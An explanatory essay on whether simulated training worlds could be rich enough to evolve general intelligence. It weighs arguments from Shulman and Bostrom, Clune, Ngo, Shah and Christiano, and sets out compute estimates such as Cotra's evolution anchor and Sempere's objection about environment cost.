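# Can simulated environments be rich enough to produce general intelligence, and how much of the richness comes from other agents?

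## What the question is and where it came from

Natural selection produced human beings, and with them general intelligence, the ability to learn and solve a wide range of unfamiliar problems. Since the 1970s some researchers have taken this as evidence about artificial intelligence (AI). They reason that if blind trial and error could produce the human mind, a computer running a similar process on a large enough scale should be able to produce something comparable. It is hard to work out how large that scale would have to be. Animals evolved in a world that already existed, with weather, rock, plants, predators and one another, but anyone repeating the process on a computer would have to supply the world as well as the animals. Researchers disagree about how rich that world would need to be, and about how much of the richness would come from the other animals in it.

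### The argument from evolution

The roboticist Hans Moravec, quoted in Shulman and Bostrom's *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), made an early version of the argument by comparing intelligence with flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane, and animal minds likewise show that intelligence is possible. The philosopher David Chalmers argued more simply that evolution produced human intelligence mechanically, so people can probably produce it too, before long. Shulman and Bostrom distinguished two arguments here, only one of which has much to do with simulated worlds.

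What they call the argument from problem difficulty treats the success of evolution as a hint about how hard the problem is. A process without foresight solved it, so it cannot be all that hard, so engineers will probably solve it too, by some method of their own. Nobody has to simulate anything. The weak point is the step from "not hard for evolution" to "not extremely hard for engineers", which depends on a confidence in engineers that has to come from somewhere else. (Someone with enough of that confidence would not need to mention evolution at all.)

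The argument from evolutionary algorithms is more literal. An evolutionary algorithm is a program that improves candidates by making varied copies and keeping the ones that do best. According to this argument, computers will soon be fast enough to carry out as much selection as nature did in the human past, and the results should then be comparable. Like the argument from problem difficulty, it assumes that intelligence on Earth was not a fluke, which is hard to establish because every observer necessarily lives on a planet where intelligence arose. It also requires an estimate of how much computing the search would take, including the computing needed to simulate the environment.

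### What a computer would have to run

Suppose a programmer wants a simulated creature that is good at finding food on a grid of squares. The creature's brain is a neural network, a mathematical function with (say) a thousand adjustable numbers, which takes in what the creature sees and outputs a direction to move. The programmer makes a hundred creatures with random numbers, lets each move a thousand times, and counts the food each one finds. Most do badly. She keeps the ten best, makes ten copies of each with small random changes, and runs the new hundred. After a thousand rounds, the creatures will probably head for food as soon as they see it, although nobody told them how. Evolution-style training uses the same procedure at enormous scale, searching over many generations or training runs and selecting for success in an environment. The environment is everything an agent (here, a creature)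 senses and acts on, including the physical world, the task and any other agents.

The unit of computation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of FLOP a machine performs per second. To choose one move, the network does about one multiplication and one addition for each of its thousand numbers, or 2,000 FLOP. A hundred creatures making a thousand moves in each of a thousand generations need 200 billion FLOP, which a laptop can do in seconds. Keeping track of the grid adds very little computation.

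If the programmer instead puts the creatures in a tank of moving water, she has to compute the flow. A million small cells of water, at a hundred operations each, require 100 million FLOP for every move. Even if all hundred creatures share one tank, the water takes five hundred times as much computation as their brains put together. The computation needed to run the training world, as distinct from the agents in it, is called the environment cost. The programmer could also have made life harder with almost no extra computation by leaving the creatures on the grid and letting them compete for the same food. Each creature's environment would then include the other ninety-nine, whose brains she was already simulating.

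Shulman and Bostrom made an estimate of this kind for the history of life. Evolutionary algorithms usually need far more computation to test candidates than to produce them, so they counted the neurons that a computer would have to simulate. They assumed that 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, each with the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, and added a factor of ten for all other animals, which makes 10²⁵ neurons. They estimated that simulating that many through a billion years of evolution in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s, depending on how much detail each neuron needs. The fastest supercomputer at the time reached 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. (The low end of their range looks like an error, because the coarsest models they mention need about 1 FLOP/s per neuron, and running 10²⁵ neurons a billion times faster than life would then take 10³⁴ FLOP/s.)

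The gap was between 15 and 28 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and Shulman and Bostrom thought that even a century of steady improvement in chips would not close it. They did expect engineers to be more efficient than natural selection. Much of natural selection's power goes into the contest between parasites and immune systems, for example, and it often favours animals that mature quickly over ones that learn well. Greater efficiency might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but they had no basis for saying which. Later forecasters have nonetheless used such totals as a rough upper bound on the computation needed for advanced AI. The best known is Ajeya Cotra's estimate of about 10⁴¹ FLOP for all the animal nervous systems in evolutionary history.

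Shulman and Bostrom counted only the computation needed to simulate nervous systems, leaving out bodies and surroundings. They then considered the objection that general intelligence could evolve only in something very close to our ancestors' world. If that required simulating physics accurately down to the microscopic scale, the computation would be infeasible. Using robots in the real world would avoid the need to simulate it, but robots act in real time, so important steps in evolution might take millions of years. Shulman and Bostrom replied that a close copy of nature is unlikely to be the best place to select for intelligence anyway. An artificial environment that rewarded abstract reasoning, rather than quick instincts or sharp eyesight, could plausibly select for it more efficiently. No demonstration of this existed in 2012. AI programs worked in abstract settings such as theorem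 proving and simple games, but none of them was general.

### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

Seven years later the machine-learning researcher Jeff Clune based a research programme on the same precedent. *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) proposed an AI-generating algorithm, a program that starts simple and learns everything needed to produce general AI. Clune contrasted this with what he called the manual approach, in which researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and then somehow fit them together. One of his reasons came from the history of computer vision. For decades researchers hand-designed the features a program should look for, such as edges and textures, but from about 2012 systems that learned their own features outperformed systems that used hand-designed ones. His other reason was evolution, the only process known to have produced general intelligence.

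The proposed program would search for the neural network's architecture (the way its units connect), learn the learning algorithm (the rule by which an agent improves with experience), and generate the environments in which the agent learns, in an order suited to what the agent can already do. Clune insisted that this is not an "evolutionary approach", because other optimisation methods could drive the overall search just as well. He took evolution as proof that such an algorithm can exist, but predicted that a good abstraction of what environments do in evolution would cut the computation needed by orders of magnitude.

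Researchers had worked on architectures and learning algorithms for decades, but Clune wrote that they had done little on generating environments, which he thought was the hardest part. The dispute about simulated worlds starts here, because an algorithm that has to invent its own training worlds needs a standard for when a world is rich enough.

Researchers already had one way to get harder challenges without designing them, called self-play. In reinforcement learning an agent learns by trial, error and reward, and in self-play it does so against or alongside copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. Clune credited self-play with large gains in the board game Go and the video game Dota, but he thought it had a ceiling because everything in the environment apart from the agents stays fixed. No amount of self-play at Go will produce an agent that can drive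 a car or write poetry. On Earth, by contrast, organisms kept creating openings for other organisms, as gazelles did for cheetahs and cheetahs did for the microbes inside them. The example is slightly awkward for Clune, because all of those openings come from other organisms, which are the counterparts of the agents in self-play. But gazelles and cheetahs also lived in a physical world with many ways to run, hide and digest, which a Go board lacks.

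Clune and his colleagues had made a first attempt at generated environments with a program called POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer). In POET, a short list of numbers sets how hilly an obstacle course is, how wide its gaps are and how tall its tree stumps are. A neural network steers a robot across the course. Once a robot does well enough, the program copies the course, alters it slightly and tries the current robots on the new version. If the new course is neither too hard for all of them nor too easy, the program keeps it and trains a copy of the best performer on it. Clune reported that a robot trained on one course often did better on another than the robot that had been stuck there. But POET could produce only obstacle courses, not a door, a lake or a chess problem. Clune wanted a method that could describe any possible environment, a property he named "Darwin Complete".

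Clune's remark that little had been done is now out of date. In *AutoEnv* (2025), language models design an environment, write its code, test it and try to fix any faults, and the system discards environments that still fail. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that practises in photorealistic worlds made by Genie 3, a neural network that generates an interactive scene from a text description or an image. Other models set the agent's tasks and score its attempts. This is close to what Clune had in mind, but SIMA 2 began as a version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, which had already learned from vast amounts of human text and images from the internet. Most of its further training data was recordings of people playing games. Its results therefore cannot show whether generated worlds could produce general intelligence from scratch.

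### Three meanings of "complex environment"

Clune described his proposal as a bet on learning in simulated worlds, and added that those worlds might have to be complex. People who argue about this use "complex" in at least three senses. They can mean that an environment takes a lot of computation to run, that it presents many different tasks, or that an agent needs intelligence to do well in it.

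An environment that takes a lot of computation to simulate doesn't necessarily demand much intelligence. Turbulent water is among the hardest things to simulate, because eddies form at every scale and affect one another, yet a trout can hold its place in a stream using reflexes and a well-shaped body, without reasoning about the eddies. Go, by contrast, has a board of 361 points that a computer can update with very little work, but people spend their lives getting better at the game. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, whom Wiblin and Harris (2019) interviewed in *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message*, called Go a reasonable guess for the hardest board game, and noted that it had still been much easier to automate than many other things humans do. So an environment can be demanding and easy to simulate, but still very narrow.

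Variety is the hardest of the three to define. A program can generate endless new mazes, but if none of them contains a loop, an agent that has learned to follow the left-hand wall can solve them all and learns nothing more from new ones. Researchers who work on open-ended learning, in which new and harder tasks keep appearing indefinitely, have tried to rule such cases out. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) requires the challenges to be both novel and learnable. Zhu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, complained that the field still had no coherent definition and proposed one. Loosely, an environment is open-ended under this definition if an agent can keep increasing its reward only by continually acquiring useful information. A row of slot machines with fixed odds does not qualify, because a player who has found the best machine has nothing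 left to learn.

These senses are easy to confuse. Materials and fluids take a lot of computation to simulate, but that does not show that intelligence needed them in order to evolve. Even if a difficult game takes little computation to run, we cannot conclude that such worlds can produce general intelligence, because the winner of the game may be able to do nothing else.

In response to Clune's proposal, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah took the position that the complexity of the real world was crucial and that it will be very hard to make simulated environments complex enough. Christiano, by contrast, has defended the view that nearly all of the complexity came from other organisms, which a simulated evolution has to include anyway.

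Researchers can calculate how much computation a simulated physical world would add at different levels of detail. The biology of intelligent animals provides evidence about whether social life or physical surroundings did more to select for large brains. Researchers have also run experiments, some with competing agents in very simple worlds and others that vary the world itself. The companies that build today's leading AI systems have had to find or make training environments too.

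## Two arguments about where the complexity comes from

Shah called the complexity of the real world "quite crucial" in a 2019 comment on Clune's proposal in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research that he edited. He thought the proposal was a natural one to pursue while computing power was growing so quickly. But such training takes so much data that developers would have to simulate most of the environments, and Shah suspected that this would make the work harder than it looked. His intuition was that Neural MMO, a simulated world in which many agents forage and fight, was nowhere near complex enough.

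Shah did not say what kind of complexity he had in mind or why it mattered. But his example, Neural MMO, has many agents, so he presumably thought that having many agents in a simple world was not enough.

### Easy paths and hard paths

The AI researcher Richard Ngo gave a fuller argument in 2020. Suppose a neural network would be generally intelligent if its adjustable numbers had the right values. Training looks for good values by small steps. Ngo asked how much better a generally intelligent network would do in the training environment than a narrow one, and how easily small steps would lead there. Each possible setting of the numbers is like a point on a landscape whose height is the size of the network's errors, and training moves downhill. Even if general intelligence is the lowest valley, training could end in a nearer one, where the network has a collection of specialised tricks and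 every small change makes it worse.

Ngo's easy paths hypothesis is that many environments strongly reward general intelligence and allow it to develop through gradual improvement. Under the hard paths hypothesis, such environments are rare, even among complicated ones that combine many separate tasks. Ngo did not claim to know which is right, but he thought hard paths plausible enough that people should expect advanced AI later than they otherwise would.

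His main evidence was the history of AI. Programs learned to play chess, Go and the strategy video game StarCraft well without general intelligence, although many researchers had once expected chess to require something like it. In each case, programming or training a system for the game made it good at that game and nothing else. Training rewards a network for its performance on particular tasks, and nobody has a principled way to reward it for what it would do on very different ones. Regularisation discourages a network from memorising its examples, but Ngo thought there was little understanding of how far that would go towards the generality of people, who can do mathematics although they never evolved for it.

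In 2020, a shortage of environments did not hold most researchers back. Nobody had failed at Go because they lacked a good simulator, and there were plenty of old video games that no single program could play well. Ngo thought this was irrelevant because he was asking about the coming decades. He asked whether researchers would know what to train on if they suddenly had 10,000 times as much computing power and algorithms from ten years in the future.

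The obvious objection to hard paths is that humans became generally intelligent without anyone designing their surroundings. Ngo answered that observers always find themselves in an environment that produced intelligence, however rare such environments are, a selection effect that Shulman and Bostrom had also worried about. Elephants are long-lived, social and large-brained, and can handle objects, yet they never reached human-level intelligence. Even that is weak evidence, because whichever species got there first would see that others had not.

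Ngo proposed a thought experiment instead. Suppose an animal species had as many neurons as a human, without adding weight or using more energy. Its body would stay fixed while its brain evolved for a hundred million years or so, and the question is whether it would ever do advanced mathematics or discover scientific laws. If easy paths are common, many species should eventually do so. Ngo expected that most would not. Some are too solitary to gain much from communicating, some could never use complex tools, and some would soon exploit other animals so well that further intelligence wouldn't help. This is a guess about an experiment nobody can run, and Ngo conceded that the selection effect applies even here, because other animals share so much of our evolutionary history.

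Ngo also listed ten things that may have steered our ancestors towards general intelligence: large groups, the calories in cooked meat, coordination in hunting, sexual selection, long childhoods, the benefits of teaching, the benefits of catching people who break norms, nimble fingers, a versatile voice and sharp senses. He drew up the list to show how many factors may have had to combine, but six of the ten are about other people, which gives a fair amount of support to the view that other agents mattered most.

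In *a review of the bio anchors report* (2022), Jennifer Lin raised a related difficulty for Cotra's estimate, which is known as the evolution anchor. She pointed out that nobody knows how to specify a set of possible brain architectures broad enough to include one capable of general intelligence but narrow enough for a computer to search efficiently. Ahuja and Schmidt collected criticisms of Cotra's figure in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, and credited Lin with pointing out that it also omits the simulated environment and whatever connects the architectures to it, which in an animal is the body, with its senses and limbs. A rerun of evolution would therefore need a set of architectures, an environment and bodies, as well as the brains that Cotra counted. Ahuja and Schmidt judged that correcting these omissions would raise the estimate, but did not quantify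 the increase.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano had argued the opposite a year before Shah wrote, in the 2018 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. Christiano, who then worked at OpenAI, said that existing machine-learning techniques would lead to general intelligence with enough computation, because evolution had used essentially the same technique. He said a naive comparison with evolution suggested that experiments some 20 orders of magnitude larger than those of the day would certainly be enough.

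Christiano said that trying an enormous number of possibilities would not be sufficient. The search would also need an environment in which reproductive success was "a sufficiently interesting objective", and a sceptic might think that nobody could build one, even with unlimited computing power. His reasons for doubting the sceptic amount to this argument:

1. Almost all of the complexity that mattered in our ancestors' environment came from other organisms.
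2. A simulated evolution already pays for those organisms, so their complexity is "something you get for free".
3. The physical world is expensive to simulate exactly, but human intelligence is not sensitive to the exact details, so invented physics would do about as well as real chemistry.
4. The details begin to matter when humans build technology that exploits them. By then human-level intelligence already exists and little further evolution takes place, so "the game is already over".

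If all four premises hold, a developer can leave out the detailed physics, and the brains account for nearly all of the project's computation. Christiano illustrated the third premise with the way materials break. A faithful account of a snapping branch would involve quantum field theory, but an ape needs to know only that branches snap if they bend too far, and some arbitrary, complicated rule about when they snap would probably have trained its brain equally well. He concluded only that there was not much evidence that the computational complexity of the world was an important part of what made humans intelligent.

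When a reader asked Shah about this passage, he replied that he knew the arguments and disagreed, but had not written up his reasons. In 2020 he wrote, in response to Ngo, that the plausibility of hard paths was one of the main reasons he expected advanced AI later than other people who thought it would come from deep learning. But he added that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had just released, had turned out to be surprisingly general, and that he had begun to put more weight on the idea that designing the environment would not be so hard. Ngo said GPT-3 had shifted his view in the same direction.

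That change of mind doesn't support Christiano's argument much. GPT-3 learned from text that people had written, so its training didn't require a simulated world in which intelligence could evolve from nothing. Shah could consistently think that text makes a good training environment and that the real world's complexity was crucial when intelligence first evolved.

The two sides are also partly addressing different questions. Christiano's premises are a reply to the view that the world has to take a lot of computation to simulate. Ngo was worried about which worlds reward general intelligence, and a world that takes little computation could be as hard to get right as one that takes a lot. Someone could accept everything Christiano said about quantum field theory and still agree with Shah that adequate simulations will be very difficult to make.

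### What comes free

The second premise is mostly right about how much computation is needed. The computer is already running the brains of every animal's rivals, as it was for the creatures competing for food on the grid, and the extra computation goes toward letting the animals see and hear one another.

Agents that learn by competing with each other will run out of things to learn if the world they share is too simple. Two programs that learn noughts and crosses against each other will soon play it perfectly, and every game after that is a draw. Clune saw this limit in self-play, where the fixed rules eventually leave the programs nothing more to learn. Animals on Earth can hide, bluff, dig, steal, store food and build nests because the physical world allows all of these. In a simulation, designers have to provide such possibilities. Ngo expected this to be hard even for the flexible handling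 of objects, which the best video games of 2020 were far from supporting.

Christiano made a similar concession elsewhere in the interview. He suggested that a good warning sign of advanced AI would be a system that performs about as well as a mouse across as broad a range of environments as mice evolved to handle. He added that assembling such a range would be quite difficult. He was talking about testing a finished system, where nobody has simulated the owls and cats. But if those environments are hard to assemble for a test, doing so for training is probably not trivial either.

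In Christiano's defence, nobody designed the Earth either. A developer with enough computing power to simulate evolution could try many sets of rules and keep those in which agents go on improving, which is roughly what Clune proposed. But if testing a world requires running a whole evolution in it, testing a thousand worlds takes a thousand times as much computation as testing one. Stopping the failures early would save most of that computation if worlds that produce good simulated insects also tend to produce good simulated apes later, but no one knows whether they do.

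Lin's point about architectures raises the same problem for brains, and here Christiano did have an answer. Evolution searched over genomes, which encode instructions for building a brain. Its procedure is not complicated at the highest level, so in the worst case a computer could search at that level too. But a genome produces a brain only through an embryo's development. Whether a small mutation yields a slightly different brain or a useless one depends on how embryos develop, and a programmer would need a substitute for that process. Christiano considered the possibility that important computation happens during development. He replied that brains spend a huge amount of energy on sending signals between neurons, which would be strange if organisms had some other way of doing interesting computation. This is a good reason to believe that animals think with their neurons, but a much weaker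 reason to believe that programmers could easily write a substitute for the embryo.

Long time spans can also increase the compute an environment needs. Some of the traits Christiano mentioned, such as curiosity and play, bring benefits over years, so a simulation might have to run many complete human lifetimes to compare two versions of curiosity. A developer could use much less compute by setting short tasks, but agents can do well at those without preparing for events months away, such as winter. In nature, a mistake that starves an animal five months later is just as fatal as one that gets it eaten today. An environment with only short tasks would leave out that pressure to plan ahead, however many other agents it contained.

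### Copies and ecosystems

Christiano spoke of letting the agent in training interact "with itself", but our ancestors interacted with leopards, antelope, snakes and bees as well as with one another. Copies of one agent have the same body and tend to have the same habits, so a population of simulated foragers that all walk on the ground will never learn to watch the sky for eagles. In a contest between different species, each also faces a different problem. A gazelle has to notice the cheetah in time, while the cheetah has to get close without being noticed.

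How serious this is depends on the size of the simulation. A simulation on the scale of Cotra's estimate could include gazelles, cheetahs and eagles, and the claim that other organisms need no extra computation would hold for every animal with a brain. But people who use Cotra's figure as an upper bound generally hope to need less computation, because engineers can skip much of what nature did. An engineer who skips the insects saves the computation for their brains but loses them from the environment. Claiming both the full saving and a full ecosystem at no extra computation would be double counting.

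The loss may not be large, because a few lines of code can imitate a mosquito well enough. Large predators, prey and rivals are harder to script because the challenge they pose comes from how they respond to the agent. But there have been far fewer of them than insects, so simulating their brains would take a small part of the original total. A developer could also train several populations with different bodies and goals and let them coevolve, with each population changing the selection pressures on the others. Whether this reduced ecosystem would be good enough depends on which species did most to shape human intelligence. If it was mainly other humans and their ancestors, then copies or near copies of the agent are close to what a developer wants.

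### Plants, microbes and bodies

Most living things have no neurons. If an estimate of the computation needed to simulate evolution counts only nervous systems, it leaves out every tree, fungus and bacterium. These organisms certainly complicated our ancestors' lives. Fruit ripens at different times in different places, many plants are poisonous, and some are edible only after soaking or cooking. Taken literally, the claim that other organisms need no extra computation is false for every organism without neurons.

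This problem is easy to fix for plants, and doing so doesn't require simulating their leaves. An animal looking for figs needs to know where the tree stands, when it fruits and whether monkeys have already been there. A program can track this with a few numbers. Poison can be a rule that makes the eater ill the next day. If the plants need to evolve defences against the animals that eat them, each can carry a few simulated genes, which take far less computation than a brain.

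Microbes seem even easier to leave out, since Shulman and Bostrom counted the fight against parasites among nature's inefficiencies. A developer who removes disease probably loses very little that trains the mind, although a few behaviours, such as avoiding rotten meat and sick companions, would disappear too.

Bodies are the difficult case. Planning how to strike one stone with another is useful only to an animal that can hold stones, and a large vocabulary is useful only to one that can make many distinct sounds. Ngo kept every animal's body unchanged in his thought experiment partly because he doubted that creatures without flexible appendages would gain much from a better brain. In a simulation, the body also limits what the other agents can do, since even a hundred clever rivals cannot throw things, tie things up or teach anyone to do so if they have no hands.

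A developer could supply good bodies at the start, with hands and a voice, and let only the brains evolve. This would skip hundreds of millions of years of bodily evolution. It relies on knowledge that was not available to natural selection, but that is reasonable in an engineering project. The simulation would then have to compute what happens when fingers touch things, such as how a wet stone slips, how a knot tightens, and how much force cracks a nut without crushing the kernel. Christiano's argument does least to answer this part of Lin's list. He counted skill at handling objects, planning in physical settings, and reasoning about social situations among the things humans evolved for, and the first two need a body in a world that responds to it.

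### When arms races stall

Ngo is the main source here for the worry about environments, but he also made one of the clearest cases for other agents. He pointed to the autocurriculum, a sequence of ever harder challenges that arises because the other agents keep improving. Suppose developers reward a group of agents in a virtual world only for collecting food. To outcompete each other, the agents might develop theories of the simulated physics, invent ways to communicate or form coalitions. Nobody would care about the virtual food, but those skills would be useful almost anywhere. Ngo compared this with human evolution, in which a very long period of selection produced abstraction, memory and an understanding of other minds. With those abilities, a person needs only a few years to learn a modern job that none of their ancestors did.

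Ngo thought this was a fairly plausible way for general intelligence to arise in machines, and Shah agreed that it was plausible and important. But Ngo was imagining large simulated worlds that allow complicated interactions, so his version needs a rich world as well as other agents.

An autocurriculum can also stop or go round in circles. In a war game, for example, players might choose between attacking at once, building defences, and putting everything into growth. Early attack beats growth, defence beats early attack, and growth eventually beats defence. A population of learning agents can cycle through these strategies indefinitely, each generation beating the one before, without getting better at the game. Developers can partly remedy this by making new agents play against old ones as well as their contemporaries. That prevents them from forgetting how to beat old strategies, though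 it doesn't give them anything new to discover.

Other races stop because a skill is useful only when others already have it. For example, a creature gains nothing by putting information into its calls unless others listen for it, and they gain nothing by listening carefully until calls contain information. This may be partly why language took so long to appear. Simulated agents would start with the same difficulty, and adding more of them wouldn't remove it.

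Arms races can also select for traits other than intelligence. Nearly every animal lineage has had predators, competitors and parasites for hundreds of millions of years, and most evolved speed, armour, poison or large numbers of young. If other organisms were enough to produce general intelligence, the Earth should have more than one species that does mathematics. This is consistent with Christiano's first premise, that most of the relevant complexity came from other organisms, but a developer needs the stronger claim that putting agents together will be enough.

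Christiano offered some support for the stronger claim in the same interview, while discussing whether human intelligence was a fluke. Octopuses seem fairly intelligent, and their last common ancestor with humans was a simple worm, so substantial intelligence evolved at least twice. Birds and mammals also became very intelligent independently. Observers would exist even if this had happened only once, so the repetition is evidence that evolution does not need extraordinary luck to get as far as an octopus. He allowed that there might still be a hard step between octopuses and humans, but did not find the idea convincing. This counts against the more extreme versions of hard paths. But octopuses, crows and apes all evolved on the same planet, with real water, rock and weather, so their intelligence shows that the Earth is a favourable environment but can't show that a simple simulated one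 would be.

A developer also has some advantages over nature. Brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection often favours smaller ones, but a simulation can set that energy use to zero. It can also forbid claws and poison, so agents have to compete in other ways. Ngo's thought experiment already assumed that brains used no energy, and he still expected most species to get stuck, but he let the animals keep all their other weapons.

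### Made-up physics, tools and fire

The last two premises concern the physical world, and much depends on what counts as technology. If Christiano meant steel and semiconductors, he was right about the order of events, because people had modern brains long before they had either. But hominins (humans and their extinct relatives) were making stone tools well over two million years ago, when their brains were less than half the size of ours, and some of them probably used fire before our own species appeared about 300,000 years ago. The properties of stone and wood therefore already affected which individuals did well while the brain was still growing. That growth may have been about halfway through when hominins began making tools.

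Christiano could accept this and rely instead on the premise about invented physics. Simulating stone tools and fire doesn't require exact chemistry. A simulation could have rules that some stones break into sharp pieces, sharp pieces cut hide, dry wood burns, fire spreads, and cooked meat yields more energy than raw meat. None of these rules takes much computation. An agent trying to discover them would face much the same problem as early humans did.

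But somebody wrote those rules because they already knew about knives and cooking. Christiano suggested that "random complicated dynamics" would be enough for the way materials break, but random dynamics might contain nothing as useful as a flint. In the real world, a small number of physical laws give every object many properties at once. Flint is hard enough to scrape wood, breaks to a sharp edge and makes sparks against the right mineral, so a person who picks it up for one purpose can stumble on the others. In a simulation with a separate rule for each use, an agent can discover only what the programmer put in. Invented physics might therefore have to be consistent, with materials that combine in ways its designer did not foresee. That requires much less than quantum field theory, but more than an arbitrary rule for snapping branches.

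The evolution of intelligence may need few such discoveries. Most animals never use tools, and much of what makes humans unusual is that they learn from one another. Christiano thought that evolution never selected directly for the ability to build a civilisation, and that our talent for accumulating culture was largely a by-product of selection for the things primates do. He doubted that monkeys fail to build a civilisation simply because they are too stupid, and blamed their social dynamics, the way they imitate one another and how often they forget what an earlier generation knew. This suggests a simulation that concentrates on imitation and teaching and keeps the physics crude. But the only useful techniques in a crude world may be ones that a creature can discover alone in an afternoon, in which case it would gain little from a better memory or a mother who teaches it patiently. This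 seems the most serious objection to Christiano's argument, because it applies even if other minds were the main thing our ancestors' brains had to deal with.

### Which premises evidence can reach

One can settle part of the claim about computation by estimating how much the world requires at a given level of physical detail and comparing that with how much the brains require. Biologists can investigate the historical claim that other organisms supplied most of the relevant complexity by comparing species with different social lives, diets and habitats. These comparisons are indirect, because social animals often also differ from solitary ones in what they eat and where they live.

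Experiments can test the other claims more directly. A researcher can test whether agents supply their own complexity by keeping a simple world fixed, adding more agents or more kinds of agent, and seeing whether they keep acquiring skills that are useful elsewhere. She can test whether invented physics is good enough by training the same agents in worlds with realistic rules, invented but consistent rules, and arbitrary rules, then testing them all on problems new to all of them. It would support Christiano if the agents from the arbitrary world did as well as the rest, and Shah if they lagged further behind as training went on.

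No one can run these experiments at anything like the scale of evolution. Small experiments might show that physical detail makes no difference to agents with the abilities of an insect, which has little use for the sharpness of flint. Christiano would expect this result, but Shah could accept it too, because the richness of the world might start to matter only for agents that are already as capable as an ape.

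## What it would cost to simulate the world as well as the brains

If Christiano was right, nearly all the computation in a simulated evolution would go to the brains rather than the world around them. Comparing estimates of the two would test this part of his argument. Ajeya Cotra estimated the computation for the brains in her 2020 report on when people might build transformative AI, meaning AI that affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The computation for the world is harder to estimate because nobody knows how much detail the simulation needs.

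### Cotra's figure for the brains

Cotra multiplied a length of time by a number of animals and by the computation each animal does. Animals with neurons appeared roughly 600 million years ago, which she rounded to 10¹⁶ seconds. For the typical animal she chose the nematode, a tiny worm that lives in soil and sediment. Estimates of how many nematodes are alive today run from 10²⁰ to 10²². Cotra took 10²¹ and assumed that each worm's nervous system does 10,000 FLOP/s, so that all of them together do 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Over the whole period this gives:

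10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s per animal = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Worms account for most of the computation in Cotra's estimate for the evolution of intelligence. In Cotra's comparison, seven billion people, at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, together do 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, which is nearly as much as the worms. But there have been billions of people for only a tiny fraction of evolutionary time, while the number of worms has probably stayed about the same.

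Simulating Shulman and Bostrom's 10²⁵ neurons at the coarsest level of detail they mention would also take about 10²⁵ FLOP/s. The agreement is partly luck, since they counted insects and she counted worms. Ahuja and Schmidt noted that estimates for a single human brain range from 10¹² to 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, and that uncertainty carries over to every figure of this kind.

Ahuja and Schmidt also compared the total of 10⁴¹ FLOP with real AI systems. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about two seconds of evolution by Cotra's count. They took this as a reason to distrust the whole framework, since two seconds of computation in worms' brains should not be enough to produce a system that can write an essay. Cotra's reasoning, however, was that human-designed training methods should be at least as efficient as natural selection. That makes 10⁴¹ a rough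 ceiling, and the true requirement could be far below it. The comparison is a problem only if 10⁴¹ is read as the amount of computation that intelligence needs.

The evolution anchor got only 10% of the weight in her forecast, according to a 2022 summary by Epoch AI. Her other estimates, based on quantities such as the computation a brain does between birth and adulthood, had medians between 10²⁸ and 10³⁷ FLOP. She kept a further 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits the report with anticipating the AI boom but says its headline forecast, centred on the 2050s, no longer seems plausible. That judgement is about the forecast as a whole and doesn't establish whether 10⁴¹ FLOP would be enough to rerun evolution.

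### Why Cotra left out the world

Cotra acknowledged that all her estimates assume that running the model in training costs far more than running its environment.

She thought a model that works only with text, images, sound or code would clearly account for most of the computation, because feeding it stored data takes almost none. She also thought that some abstract mathematical environments might be rich enough to support very intelligent agents and still take very little computation to run. She was less sure about a model that has to learn in a simulated world with complicated physics or other creatures, but she still expected the model to use most of the computation. As far as she knew, the programs that play video games used about as much computation as the game engines did. Those programs were far from perfect players, so a larger network could keep improving in the same game, and she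 saw no reason why environments' computing needs would grow faster than agents'. If a world needs several intelligent agents, they can all be copies of the one in training.

This last point is close to Christiano's claim that other organisms require no extra computation. The comparison with game engines is weaker for small brains. A computer that can run the video game Minecraft performs about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s. That adds 0.05% to the computation for a human brain (10¹⁵ FLOP/s), but it is 50 million times the computation for a nematode's brain (10⁴ FLOP/s). Cotra's assumption is therefore fairly safe for a simulation full of apes but looks doubtful for one full of worms, which make up nearly all the animals in her calculation.

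### Sempere's objection

The forecaster Nuño Sempere, in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022), objected that a computer can't work out what a neuron does without also computing the input that reaches it from outside. The Go-playing program AlphaGo had to keep track of the board as well as run its network. Similarly, anyone simulating evolution has to compute the sights, smells and blows that the brains respond to.

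Simulating a Go board takes almost no computation, so the analogy doesn't show that the omission is large. Sempere said he didn't know how large it was. His examples of possible worlds ranged from Minecraft to a planet with a full atmosphere, for which he cited a £1.2 billion supercomputer built solely to simulate weather. Misha Yagudin, who discussed the problem with him, suggested a scale for judging the error. If the environment adds 10% to the computation, the error is within the precision of the estimate. If the environment takes as much computation as the brains, the error is "concerning". Ten times as much is a mistake, and ten billion times as much is a disaster.

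Yagudin's scale is strict at the lower end, because Cotra's figure could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand, and a world that doubled the total would hardly matter. A factor of ten billion would matter a great deal to anyone who treats the evolution anchor as a ceiling, as Sempere had. He found it a particularly forceful argument that using as much computation as evolution did would probably produce something as intelligent as a human. He thought most other people should change their forecasts only slightly, because they gave the anchor so little weight.

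### How much world the budget would buy

A commenter on Sempere's post calculated how detailed the simulated world could be without noticeably changing the total computation. Simulating the brains takes 10²⁵ FLOP per simulated second. Using another 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP per simulated second for the world raises the total by 40%, which is negligible in a calculation this rough.

The Earth's surface, including the oceans, is about 5 × 10¹⁴ square metres. Dividing the computing budget evenly over that area gives 8 × 10⁹ FLOP/s per square metre, or roughly 10¹² FLOP/s for each cell of 10 metres by 10 metres. The reader compared that with a high-end graphics card and thought it was probably enough. It is also about twice what a Minecraft computer can do, so each cell could run its own video game.

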